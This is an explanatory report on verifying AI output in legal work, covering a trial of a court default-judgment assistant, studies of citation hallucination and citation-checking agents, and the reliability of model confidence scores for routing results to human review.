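Suppose a memo says a tenant's notice period is 30 days and links to clause 14.2 of the lease. Clause 14.2 does give 30 days, so the claim passes a quick comparison. But clause 14.1, just above it, limits that right to the first year, and an amendment signed two years later changes 30 days to 60. A reviewer who reads the text around the linked clause will find the limit, but the link doesn't help them find the amendment, which they have to look for separately.

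Looking for contrary evidence is the slowest part of checking a claim against its source, and reviewers in a hurry will probably drop it first. A firm can save time more safely by deciding in advance which claims need this search, such as a notice period the client will act on next week, and which usually don't, such as the spelling of a party's address.

### The trial with law students

The Stanford team tested the Default Assistant on 66 law students in a four-hour session. The students first had 80 minutes of training that a research attorney from the court helped design. The team then randomly assigned each student to work with or without the assistant. Both groups used the same case files and the same checklist of seven requirements, and saw a 10-minute countdown for each case.

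The 66 students reviewed 12 cases each, which would make 792 reviews. The analysis uses only 408, about half, with 204 from each group. These all come from 168 cases that the team had kept out of development. The paper does not explain why the other reviews are missing, but the analysis pairs the two groups' results by case, which may account for some of them.

With the assistant, the accuracy of the students' decisions on requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37, which saved roughly a minute and a half per case. The students' confidence in their answers rose by only 2.2 points out of 100, which could be chance.

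The table gives the results by requirement. The first two columns of results and the time savings come from the paper. The counts of defects and wrong rejections are calculated from its rounded rates. A wrong rejection, or false flag, is a valid item that the student marked as defective.

| Requirement | Accuracy without → with | Time saved | Defects caught without → with | Wrong rejections without → with |
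|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the last payment date, and the plaintiff sued in time | 78% → 88% | 34% | 29 → 31 of 32 | 42 → 23 |
| Evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% → 95% | 30% | 11 → 12 of 14 | 26 → 9 |
| Evidence supports the debtor's last known address | 85% → 92% | 31% | 13 → 12 of 19 | 25 → 9 |
| The file identifies and supports every later owner of the debt | 88% → 93% | 18% | 3 → 3 of 6 | 22 → 11 |
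| A contract or statement shows agreement to the debt | 95% → 98% | 7% | No defects | 10 → 4 |
| The file has a valid sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | 30% | No defects | 7 → 3 |
| The request asks for no more than the complaint did | 90% → 91% | 24% | 11 → 17 of 18 | 13 → 18 |
| All requirements | 88% → 94% | 26% | 67 → 75 of 89 | 145 → 77 |

The accuracy gains for the payment date, the balance and the address are statistically significant. So are all the time savings except those for the later owners and for agreement to the debt. Worledge and colleagues note that the biggest time savings came where students had to search several pages for a specific fact. They recommend using such assistants for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they can find it. This is a good rule for deciding which legal work should use linked passages, and dates and amounts fit it better than legal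 arguments do.

The effect on the catch rate is much less certain. Assisted students caught about 75 of the 89 defects (84%), and unassisted students caught about 67 (75%). Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, that the request for judgment not exceed the demand in the complaint. On the other requirements, assisted students caught 58 of 71 defects and unassisted students caught 56. A simple comparison of the overall catch rates gives a p-value of about 0.14, so if the assistant had no effect on catches, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

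Even the gain on that one requirement is hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to one or two cases, but the difference between 17 of 18 and 11 of 18 is six reviews. Both can be true only if several students reviewed the same defective case. The assisted students also wrongly rejected more valid requests on this requirement, 18 against 13, so the gain may partly reflect a greater tendency to reject.

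The result depends on only a few cases, as an earlier version of the paper shows. That version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), had 217 reviews per group and an accuracy gain of 4.9 points. By the same arithmetic, assisted students caught 87 of 105 defects and unassisted students caught 81. Without the comparison of request and complaint, the assisted group caught one fewer defect than the unassisted group.

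Nearly all of the accuracy gain therefore comes from fewer false flags. Assisted students made 76 fewer wrong decisions than unassisted students, including 68 fewer rejections of valid items. The false flag rate fell from about 11% to 6%. This is useful because each false flag requires a second look or makes a plaintiff amend papers that were already in order. But a missed defect can be far worse for the debtor, since the plaintiff may be able to take the money out of the debtor's wages. A single accuracy figure counts both errors equally. Of the 11 defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, assisted students caught nine and unassisted students caught eight.

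### Over-reliance in the trial

Worledge and colleagues also checked for over-reliance by counting the cases where the assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation on an item that the unassisted student got right. They found a few such cases for most requirements. But students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

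The figures also imply that students overrode a fair amount of good advice. Based on its rounded accuracy, the assistant alone would have made about 104 wrong decisions on these cases. The assisted students made 91. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, at most about 52 of their errors came from accepting bad advice, and at least roughly 40 came from rejecting correct advice or running out of time.

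So the students added only about one percentage point to what the software achieved alone, and the paper does not show that this difference is more than chance. On the comparison of request and complaint, the assistant alone did better than the students who used it, 93% against 91%. A court would still have reason to keep the reviewer, because somebody has to answer for the decision and a point of accuracy across thousands of cases is worth having. But these results suggest that teaching reviewers when to accept a recommendation could matter as much as teaching them to doubt it.

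### Quick review against slow review

The trial compares two quick reviews, so it does not directly measure how much quality quick review loses. The team's answer key allows a rough comparison with a slower review. For the key, three trained law students independently labelled each case, and the majority label became the answer. Each reading took about 14 minutes, for a total of about 42 minutes per case, compared with a little over four minutes for an assisted student in the trial.

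Judged against this key, assisted students missed 14 defects in 204 reviews. The slow method takes about 38 minutes more per case, or 129 hours over the 204 reviews, which is roughly nine hours for each extra defect found. The extra time is worthwhile if missing a defect does more harm than nine hours of a law student's work is worth. That is probably true of a judgment on a debt that was too old to sue over, but probably not of a wrong address. This estimate leaves out the 77 false flags, and counting them would also favour the slow method.

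It also treats the slow method as perfect, because the key defines the right answer. But the students who made the key disagreed with each other on the last payment date in 12% of cases and on the comparison of request and complaint in 10%, so some of the errors counted in the trial may be errors in the key.

### Limits of the trial

The participants were new to the task, but court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. Experienced attorneys might be better at spotting a bad recommendation, or they might gain less from the help because they already know where to look.

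The students also had up to 10 minutes per case, while the court averages four. With less time, unassisted reviewers would probably miss more, which would make the assistant look better. But the time saving could disappear, since both groups might use all the time they had. The students also worked from a checklist that the court does not normally use, and that alone may have improved their accuracy.

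When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished item as satisfied, so a slow student missed any remaining defects and raised no false flags on those items. This rule lowers the catch rate of the group that runs out of time more often, presumably the one without the assistant. Unassisted students needed just under six minutes on average, so most of them probably finished, but the average doesn't show how often they ran out of time on the hardest files.

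Another weakness is that each group's 204 reviews cover at most 168 different cases, so one unusual file can count several times. This matters more for the catch rate than for the time saving, because there were only 89 defects in total.

The trial's most important gap is that no group saw recommendations without linked passages. It tested the combined effect of recommendations, explanations and quotes, so it cannot show how much the links contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite other research in which explanations that let people check the evidence reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. This makes it plausible that the links helped.

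Four hours is also too short to show whether people stop opening the links once they trust the system. The team plans a year-long study at the court, which could answer that question. Stanford Law School (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

### Highlights and summaries

An older experiment comes closer to separating the effect of highlighted source text from that of a written answer. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 students from nine American law schools to answer questions about three legal complaints. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlights in the text, and the rest saw both or neither.

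Students without AI took 1,338 seconds on average. Students with highlights alone took 941, about 30% less. Summaries alone saved no time, and students with both were slower than those with highlights alone. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, between 85% and 88%.

This is some evidence that showing people where to look helps more than giving them another text to read, but it is weak evidence about checking AI output. The researchers used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI summary ready to publish, so the students never had to catch a bad one. The highlights marked the words that most influenced the summary and did not link to the answers to particular questions. The students did the experiment in early 2022, with a model much older than today's.

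The study suggests that people still read the rest of a document when parts of it are highlighted. Students with highlights were as likely as those without them to read to the end of a complaint. In a parallel study with the same participants, students with highlights also divided their time among the parts of the document in the same proportions as students without them.

The task in *Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) was closer to a lawyer's review. Two legally trained employees of Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, checked AI summaries of complaints. Nielsen and colleagues report that highlighting the words that influenced the summary cut the time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The reviewers came to trust the summaries more, but the researchers did not grade the reviewers' work, so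 we don't know whether that trust was deserved. The study also had too few reviewers to support firm conclusions.

### Real passages that mislead

Extracting quotes and matching them to the file can nearly eliminate fabricated quotations, but a claim can still be false or unsupported by the genuine passage it cites. In the 2024 study of citations, when the system searched for sources after writing, about two-thirds of its failed citations led to text that shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. One answer explained why people use plain English and linked to a page about the house style of an international standards body. The legal equivalent is a case that discusses the right doctrine but decides a different question.

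A linked passage can also be slightly more general than the claim. Suppose a contract requires notice "in writing" and a summary tells the client to send a registered letter. The linked clause looks right, and only a reviewer who compares the exact words will see that the summary has added a condition.

Direct quotations failed differently in the study. Of 1,383 quoted citations, three failed, all because the words were taken out of context. In one, a user asked about the right to property under India's constitution, and the system quoted a statement from an online exam question that asked which of several statements were correct. Court decisions can mislead in the same way, because judges often set out an argument in full before they reject it. Reading the text around the passage therefore has to be a separate step.

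Omissions are harder still, because a missing case or clause has no link to open.

The Default Assistant partly avoids this problem with its checklist. If the file contains no proof of the last payment, the assistant must still answer the question about it, and "Not Satisfied" alerts the reviewer to the gap. An office can use the same method for other work where it knows in advance what the document should contain, such as a lease summary with fixed headings. But the list must be complete. The assistant's requirements date from September 2025, and several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit second-hand evidence. If they adopt it, a file could satisfy every item on the list and still fail the stricter test until somebody updates the system. For open-ended legal research, nobody can write the full list beforehand.

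Even with a checklist, a "Not Satisfied" answer is harder to check than a "Satisfied" one. One good passage can prove that the evidence exists, but the reviewer has to search the rest of the file to confirm that it doesn't, because the assistant looked at no more than 10 pages for each question.

### Legal research tools

Commercial research tools have offered linked sources for years. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), the Stanford study cited in the ABA's opinion, tested three of them with more than 200 legal questions. The tools were LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

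Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. The Westlaw product was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so it often avoided errors by not answering fully. These rates are per answer, not per claim.

A lawyer has to open the cited source, but two of the study's examples show that this catches only some errors. The Westlaw product described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, which anyone who opened the rules would discover. Lexis+ AI applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, a Supreme Court decision that the Court overruled in 2022. Opening *Casey* would not expose that error, so the reviewer would have to look for later decisions, which is again a search for contrary evidence.

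LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That claim covers only the citations, not the sentences they accompany. Magesh and colleagues call the vendors' claims overstated.

The 2024 rates do not describe the tools that lawyers use now. Thomson Reuters has moved its legal assistant, CoCounsel, from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude and rebuilt it from the ground up, according to Steptoe. Old rates are still cited, however. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system that audits each legal claim against its cited source, takes its figure of 17% to 43% for commercial products from earlier audits.

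*If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It* (Colbert, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. Colbert heads the company's litigation product, so this is the maker's description and not an independent test. CoCounsel's Verify function, launched in February 2026, shows every assertion in a research report beside the relevant source passages and suggests further research. A "citation ledger" tracks the sources the AI uses and confirms that the AI read each one. The company's KeyCite service flags cases that courts have overruled in part and statutes that may soon change.

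As described, Verify takes over the search for the passage, and KeyCite covers part of the search for contrary evidence. The suggestions for further research might also reveal an omission. The ledger is less useful to a lawyer than it sounds, because it records what the software read, not what the lawyer read. Steptoe similarly says of the rebuilt product that a link shows that a source exists, but not that the source supports the sentence, is still good law or fits the record.

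Colbert gives no error rates for these features, so a firm would need its own test before relying on them to check less.

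## Using software to check citations before a lawyer does

Linked passages make each comparison quicker, but a person still has to make every one. Software can check the citations first, so that a lawyer starts with the ones that look wrong. Some checks only require looking things up, which a program does reliably. Deciding whether a page supports a claim takes judgment, and AI models get it wrong too often for a lawyer to trust a citation just because a model found no problem with it.

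### Five checks, from cheap to hard

Software can separately test several parts of a citation to an American case. In 217 F.R.D. 309, 322, which cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 is the volume of Federal Rules Decisions (F.R.D.), 309 is the page where the opinion begins, and 322 is the page said to support the claim. A full citation also gives the names of the parties, the court and the year.

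| Check | What the software does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Looks up the volume, series and first page | A case database |
| Does the name match? | Compares the name in the draft with the name in the database | A case database |
| Does the quotation appear? | Searches the opinion for the quoted words | The full text of the opinion |
| Does the cited page support the claim? | Compares the page with the claim | The text with page numbers, and a model's judgment |
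| Is it still good law? | Looks for later decisions that overrule or limit the case | A citator (a database of how later courts treated each case), then judgment about whether the later decision affects this point |

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an error from a real filing. The filing cited *Zubulake* correctly but quoted a sentence, about a "nondelegable" duty, that is not in the opinion. Searching the opinion for the quotation would expose this error, but looking up the case and its name would not.

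Even the simple checks need rules about which differences to ignore. The program has to allow for abbreviated names, because "FOP Lodge No. 89" is an acceptable short form of "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". When checking quotations, it should ignore differences in brackets and spacing but flag changes in wording, because a misquotation may differ from the original by only a word or two.

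A genuine quotation can still mislead. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research report that cited a real Chinese appeal judgment for the view that a transfer of land rights was a gift. That view appears in the judgment as one party's argument, which the court rejected. Text matching can't detect this kind of error, so the software needs a model that can follow the court's reasoning.

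The check for whether a case is still good law has the least evidence behind it. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions, doesn't record this. Neither their study nor Verma's tests whether software detects overruled cases. Li and colleagues do check whether Chinese statutes are still in force, which is simpler because a database can record one status for the whole statute. One status may not be enough for a case, because a later court can reject one part of the decision and leave the part that a brief relies on untouched.

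### How often models make up citations

Checking that cited cases exist is necessary only as long as models invent them. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and the commercial database Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

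The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

The chance that a document contains a hallucinated citation depends on the number of citations as well as the hallucination rate per citation. Documents from the eight models had about 11 citations each. If errors are independent, about 13% of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one hallucinated citation at the GPT-4o rate, and about 53% would at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which raises the chance further.

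These rates may be higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers modelled their requests on filings in which AI had already invented cases. But the rates leave out misquotations, wrong page numbers and unsupported citations, so the share of citations with any error could be higher. Either way, the quick checks are worth running on every draft.

### Agents that check excerpts from briefs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can find such errors. They built a set of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 were short AI-written statements of what a case had decided. They set aside 390 of the 1,300 excerpts for the test.

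Several models worked as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over several steps. Each agent could look up citations in CourtListener, read opinions and search the web, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. It kept a running list of the citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled.

The agent built on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without tools, so access to sources matters a great deal. The three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* suggest that asking a chatbot to check its own draft is a poor substitute.

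Only 40.8% of the GPT-5 agent's flags were real errors, a share called precision. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, had a precision of 76.1% with the model Opus 4.8 but caught only 62.8% of the errors. The table breaks down the catch rates. The numbers of planted errors are calculated from the published rates.

| Kind of error | Errors in the test | GPT-5 agent caught | Claude Code caught |
|---|---|---|---|
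| Fabricated citation | 31 | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched case name | 57 | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 53 | 53% | Very few (implied by the total) |
| Misquotation | 42 | 95% | 72% |
| Unsupported citation | 131 | 83% | 66% |
| All | 314 | 84% | 63% |

The perfect score on fabricated citations is not very impressive, because the researchers invented the series of law reports they cited, so any lookup would fail. Claude Code still missed two of the 31. It also missed about one in six mismatched names, perhaps because it sometimes searched for an opinion by its content without verifying the volume or database number. An ordinary program would look up every citation by that number, so a firm has little reason to use an agent for this part of the work.

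The 83% for unsupported citations may also overstate how well the agent would do on a careful brief. More than half of the unsupported citations in the full set came from the 300 AI-written statements, 258 of which were wrong. An agent that flagged nearly everything in that group would have scored well. In a careful brief, most statements about cases are right, and the wrong ones are probably subtler.

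### The cost of false flags

Which agent is more useful depends on how long false flags take to dismiss. By the same arithmetic, the GPT-5 agent found 265 errors and raised about 385 false flags, while Claude Code found about 197 errors and raised about 62 false flags. The GPT-5 agent thus raised nearly five more false flags for each extra error it found. If each false flag takes 15 minutes to dismiss, as in the earlier memo example, that adds a little over an hour of review for each extra error.

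But about a quarter of the citations in the set were deliberately wrong. Suppose only 5% are wrong in a real draft, and both agents catch errors and flag correct citations at the same rates as before. The GPT-5 agent's precision would then drop from 41% to about 10%, and Claude Code's from 76% to about 34%. For each additional error it caught compared with Claude Code, the GPT-5 agent would raise about 29 more false flags, which would take more than seven hours to check. That could still be worthwhile for a brief in a large case, but hardly for an internal memo.

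Many false flags come from gaps in the CourtListener database rather than from bad reasoning. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, the GPT-5 agent 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The better agents looked elsewhere before deciding. In one case, the GPT-5 agent confirmed a decision missing from CourtListener by finding another court's opinion that cited it.

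CourtListener lacked 2,854, or about 10%, of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from the appeal briefs. At that rate, if a brief had 100 citations and two were fabricated, a plain lookup would leave the two fabricated citations and about ten real ones unmatched. A person would then have to search for about 12 cases instead of 100. A firm with a commercial database should have fewer unmatched citations.

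Long documents also cause problems for agents, which can run out of steps. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a failed search, and reaching the limit explains more than a third of the errors it missed. Half of the excerpts had at most two citations, whereas the longest brief that the researchers collected had over 1,000.

The agents also found more than ten errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing *Fuentes v. Shevin* as "Shervin". Most were harmless, but a wrong volume number can slow down a judge's clerk.

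### Wrong pages in the right case

The GPT-5 agent did worst on wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing data, because often only Westlaw and LexisNexis have the page numbers. About 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Better access to this data would presumably help, but Verma's experiment suggests it would not solve the problem.

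Verma gave models the text of a cited page, so they didn't have to find it, and asked whether it supported the claim it was cited for. The citations came from court opinions and legal briefs. Some were correct, and in others Verma had replaced the case or changed only the page number. Verma tested 13 models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

The tools caught 93% to 100% of citations in which the correct case had been replaced with an unrelated one. When the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, they caught 74% to 93%. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, making a wrong page stand out more, but did not test this.

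Models failed because they accepted a page on the right topic as support for the claim. For example, one opinion quoted page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's casino bonds for the rule that courts must analyze statements in context. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation, wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, and supplied a sentence that was not there.

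GPT-5 gave this kind of explanation for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it, so a reviewer should look at the page before reading the explanation.

Some of the planted errors may not be real errors, since two pages of the same decision can support the same point. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from opinions and 23 from briefs, and on average they agreed with the study's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The software may therefore catch a somewhat larger share of real errors than the study reported, but probably not enough to make it reliable when it flags nothing.

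### Stricter instructions

Verma then told the models to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, to judge only that page and not the whole case, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. Every model caught more wrong pages in court opinions, by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also flagged more correct citations. GPT-4.1 caught 66% of wrong pages, up from 38%, while its false flag rate rose from 11% to 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78%, up from 59%, while its false flag rate tripled to 36%.

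So the instructions mostly made the models flag more, both correctly and falsely. Claude Opus 4.6 was a partial exception, because its catch rate rose from 36.5% to 51.5% while its false flag rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

For checking quotations, a text search works better than giving the model stricter instructions. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a claim that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of these errors, but telling GPT-5 to look for the words raised its catch rate on such citations by only 14 percentage points. A firm should run the text search first and ask the model only about claims that the search can't settle.

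### One hundred pinpoint citations

To estimate how many errors will remain, a reviewer needs the published rates and the share of citations that were wrong to begin with. With the ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 56.3% of wrong pages and falsely flagged 11.0% of correct citations. At those rates, if five of 100 pinpoint citations in court opinions gave the wrong page, the model would catch about three of the errors, miss about two, and falsely flag about ten correct citations.

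- Errors found: 5 × 0.563 = 2.8
- False flags: 95 × 0.11 = 10.5
- Total flagged: about 13
- Errors missed: 5 − 2.8 = 2.2, among the 87 citations without a flag

The error rate among the unflagged citations is 2.5% (2.2 ÷ 87), compared with 5% among all citations before the check. A lawyer who checks only the flagged citations reads 13 pages instead of 100 but leaves just under half of the errors in place.

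The flags help a lawyer decide which citations to check first. About one in five flagged citations is wrong, compared with one in 40 of the rest. A lawyer with time to check only 13 pages would find 2.8 errors on average by following the flags, compared with 0.7 by picking pages at random.

The same calculation for other models shows why a firm should look at more than one figure.

| Model and instructions | Errors found, of 5 | False flags, of 95 | Total flagged | Errors missed | Error rate among unflagged |
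|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 2.8 | 10.5 | 13 | 2.2 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stricter | 3.4 | 13.0 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7 | 2.4 | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter | 4.1 | 61.0 | 65 | 0.9 | 2.5% |

With stricter instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 misses slightly more errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro does with ordinary instructions, but it gives the lawyer about half as many pages to read. GPT-4o-mini finds most of the errors only because it flags almost two-thirds of the citations. The error rate among the 35 citations it doesn't flag is no lower than among the 87 that Gemini doesn't flag.

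These figures are estimates. Verma's false flag rates appear to cover all correct citations, including those without a page number, so the rate for pinpoint citations alone could differ. The results also depend on the assumed 5%. If only one page number in 100 were wrong, Gemini would still flag about 11 citations, and nearly all of those flags would be false.

### Whether filtering removes too much

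Software could also correct the draft so that the lawyer doesn't have to resolve flags, but the easiest way to fix a bad citation is to delete it, which leaves the claim with less support or none.

Li and colleagues tested this on 72 research tasks in Chinese law. An AI system with search tools for statutes and cases wrote a report on each. A language model then produced two revised versions of each report, one using only the results of the existence check and the other also using information on which citations misdescribed their source or did not support the claim.

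The researchers gave every citation three scores from 0 to 1, for whether it exists, how accurately it is described and how well it supports the claim, and multiplied them together. The Trust score is the average of these products. A separate Support score measures how much legal authority a report supplies, whether or not it uses that authority correctly.

| | Original reports | Revised for existence only | Revised for all three |
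|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.743 | 0.813 | 0.888 |
| Support | 0.486 | 0.449 | 0.422 |
| Citations to statutes and similar rules | 849 | 751 | 748 |
| Citations to cases | 146 | 104 | 74 |

Trust rises while Support falls, and deletion alone can explain the whole gain in Trust from the existence-only revision. The average existence score in the original reports was 0.911, so deleting everything that failed the check would raise Trust to roughly 0.743 ÷ 0.911 = 0.816, almost exactly what the revision achieved.

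The revisions also removed real cases. The checker could find about 117 of the 146 cases in the original reports. After the existence-only revision it could find 102, although the feedback had not flagged the other 15. After the full revision, at most 74 remained. Some of the cases removed in the full revision were rightly removed because the report had misused them, but the study does not give the number.

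The full revision kept almost as many statutes as the existence-only version, and the score for describing them accurately rose from 0.943 to 0.974, so the model probably corrected a fair number of descriptions instead of just deleting statutes. This is encouraging, but the same checking method supplied the feedback and graded the result. It relied mainly on databases to check existence and on a language model for the other two questions. Its scores matched an expert's 94% of the time in a sample that both graded.

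A system can also get a high Trust score by citing very little, and a report with no citations scores a perfect 1. Farui, a Chinese legal AI product, had the highest Trust score in the main comparison (0.913), but it cited no cases and scored 0.03 for Support. A firm that judged tools only by the share of good citations would choose Farui.

When software automatically deletes a bad citation, it replaces an error the lawyer could see with an omission. It should therefore mark where the citation was, so that the lawyer can look for a better authority or drop the claim.

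### Which checks can replace a lawyer's work

A program should search a trusted database for every cited case, compare the names, and list the citations it could not resolve. If the database has a decision with the cited name at the cited volume and page, the lawyer doesn't need to look it up. A person still needs to check any citation without a match, because the database may be incomplete. This process also fits the New South Wales rule that authors may not rely solely on generative AI for verification, since a database lookup is not generative AI.

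Software can also take over checking quotations word for word against the opinion, if it has the full text from a reliable source. An exact match doesn't show whose words they are, so the lawyer still has to read the surrounding text.

The checks for support and for good law can only help the lawyer decide what to read first. The lawyer should read flagged pages early and carefully, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a page is right when models miss around half of the wrong ones. In a court filing, the lawyer has to read every cited authority anyway, under *Park*. There the software saves time only on searching and comparing, which still matters in a brief with 100 citations. For an internal memo, a lawyer could reasonably leave some unflagged citations unread if an error rate of 2% or 3% is acceptable.

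Models newer than those in these studies may well do better, but a firm shouldn't assume so. In Verma's results for court opinions, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 (48.5% against 55.5%), and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu and colleagues published their excerpts and code, so a firm or vendor can run the same test on a newer model before relying on it to choose which citations a lawyer reads first.

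## Sending only uncertain results to a reviewer

An AI system that extracts clauses from hundreds of contracts can attach a confidence score to each result, a number meant to show how likely the result is to be right. The firm picks a threshold, sends every result that scores below it to a reviewer, and accepts the rest unread. This can save more time than linked passages or citation checkers, because most of the results are never opened. But it works only if wrong results tend to get low scores, and they often don't.

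### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. Software can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole result. The score measures how likely the text was, so text that doesn't answer the question can still score high. For example, if a model puts a contract's signature date in the field for its start date, every digit may have a high probability because the date is on the page.

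The firm can also ask the model to state how confident it is, which works with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was more reliable than their token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence is still a weak guide to whether its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model did not give the most accurate confidence figures. Several models did worse on its measure than a person would by guessing at random and saying so. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as questions got harder. This is a serious flaw in a method that relies on low confidence scores to pick out the hard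 questions.

Software can also send a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This exposes answers that vary by chance, but not an error that the model repeats every time. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each invoice and order form through a model five times. Overall, agreement was no better than stated confidence at separating right values from wrong ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent repeated requests about contracts to ten models and also report, in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, that consistent answers can repeat the same error.

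Comparing the answers of two different models is usually more informative, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. This requires a second model call, and both models can still give the same wrong answer.

### The Indian study

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) show how unreliable an AI's stated confidence can be on legal questions in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* They wrote 60 short disputes under Indian contract law, based on known cases but without the names and dates that would identify those cases. Ten of the disputes concerned a 2018 amendment that made courts more willing to order a party to perform a contract.

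In early 2026 they put the disputes to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They counted a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 as a high-confidence error.

| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts, of 60 | Wrong with a score of 9 or 10 | High-confidence errors as a share of all 60 |
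|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

All of Meta AI's wrong verdicts came with a score of 9 or 10. A firm that reviewed only answers scored below 9 would have found none of them, and three of ChatGPT's seven wrong verdicts. In one dispute, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for curing a breach, where the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice.

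John and colleagues suggest that the chatbots followed older judgments because these outnumber judgments under the amended law. All three chatbots were indeed least accurate on the ten disputes about the amendment. But 14 of Meta AI's 19 errors came from the other 50 disputes, so this can explain at most five of its errors.

The prompt probably raised the confidence scores, because it told each chatbot to act as a jurist equal to a justice of India's Supreme Court and to give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues accept that this may have affected the confidence they recorded. The test was also small, and 19 errors in 60 disputes are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 21% to 44%. The high-confidence error rate leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't measure how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers don't present it as a measure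 of calibration.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence scores and how often the results are in fact right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the results that it scores at 90% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the results into bands by score, take the gap in each band between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more results:

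expected calibration error = sum over bands of (results in band ÷ all results) × |share correct − average score|

*Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) used models to classify companies' activities under EU rules on sustainable investment. When given the full company report, Gemini Flash 2.5 had a calibration error of 0.684, meaning its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 68 percentage points.

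Good calibration alone does not make a score useful for choosing what to review. Suppose 8% of a firm's extracted clauses are wrong and the system scores every clause at 92%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the firm can't tell from them which clauses to review. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point more generally. Conversely, a system that scores every right answer at 99% and every wrong one at 97% is badly calibrated when many answers are wrong, but a threshold of 98% would separate them perfectly.

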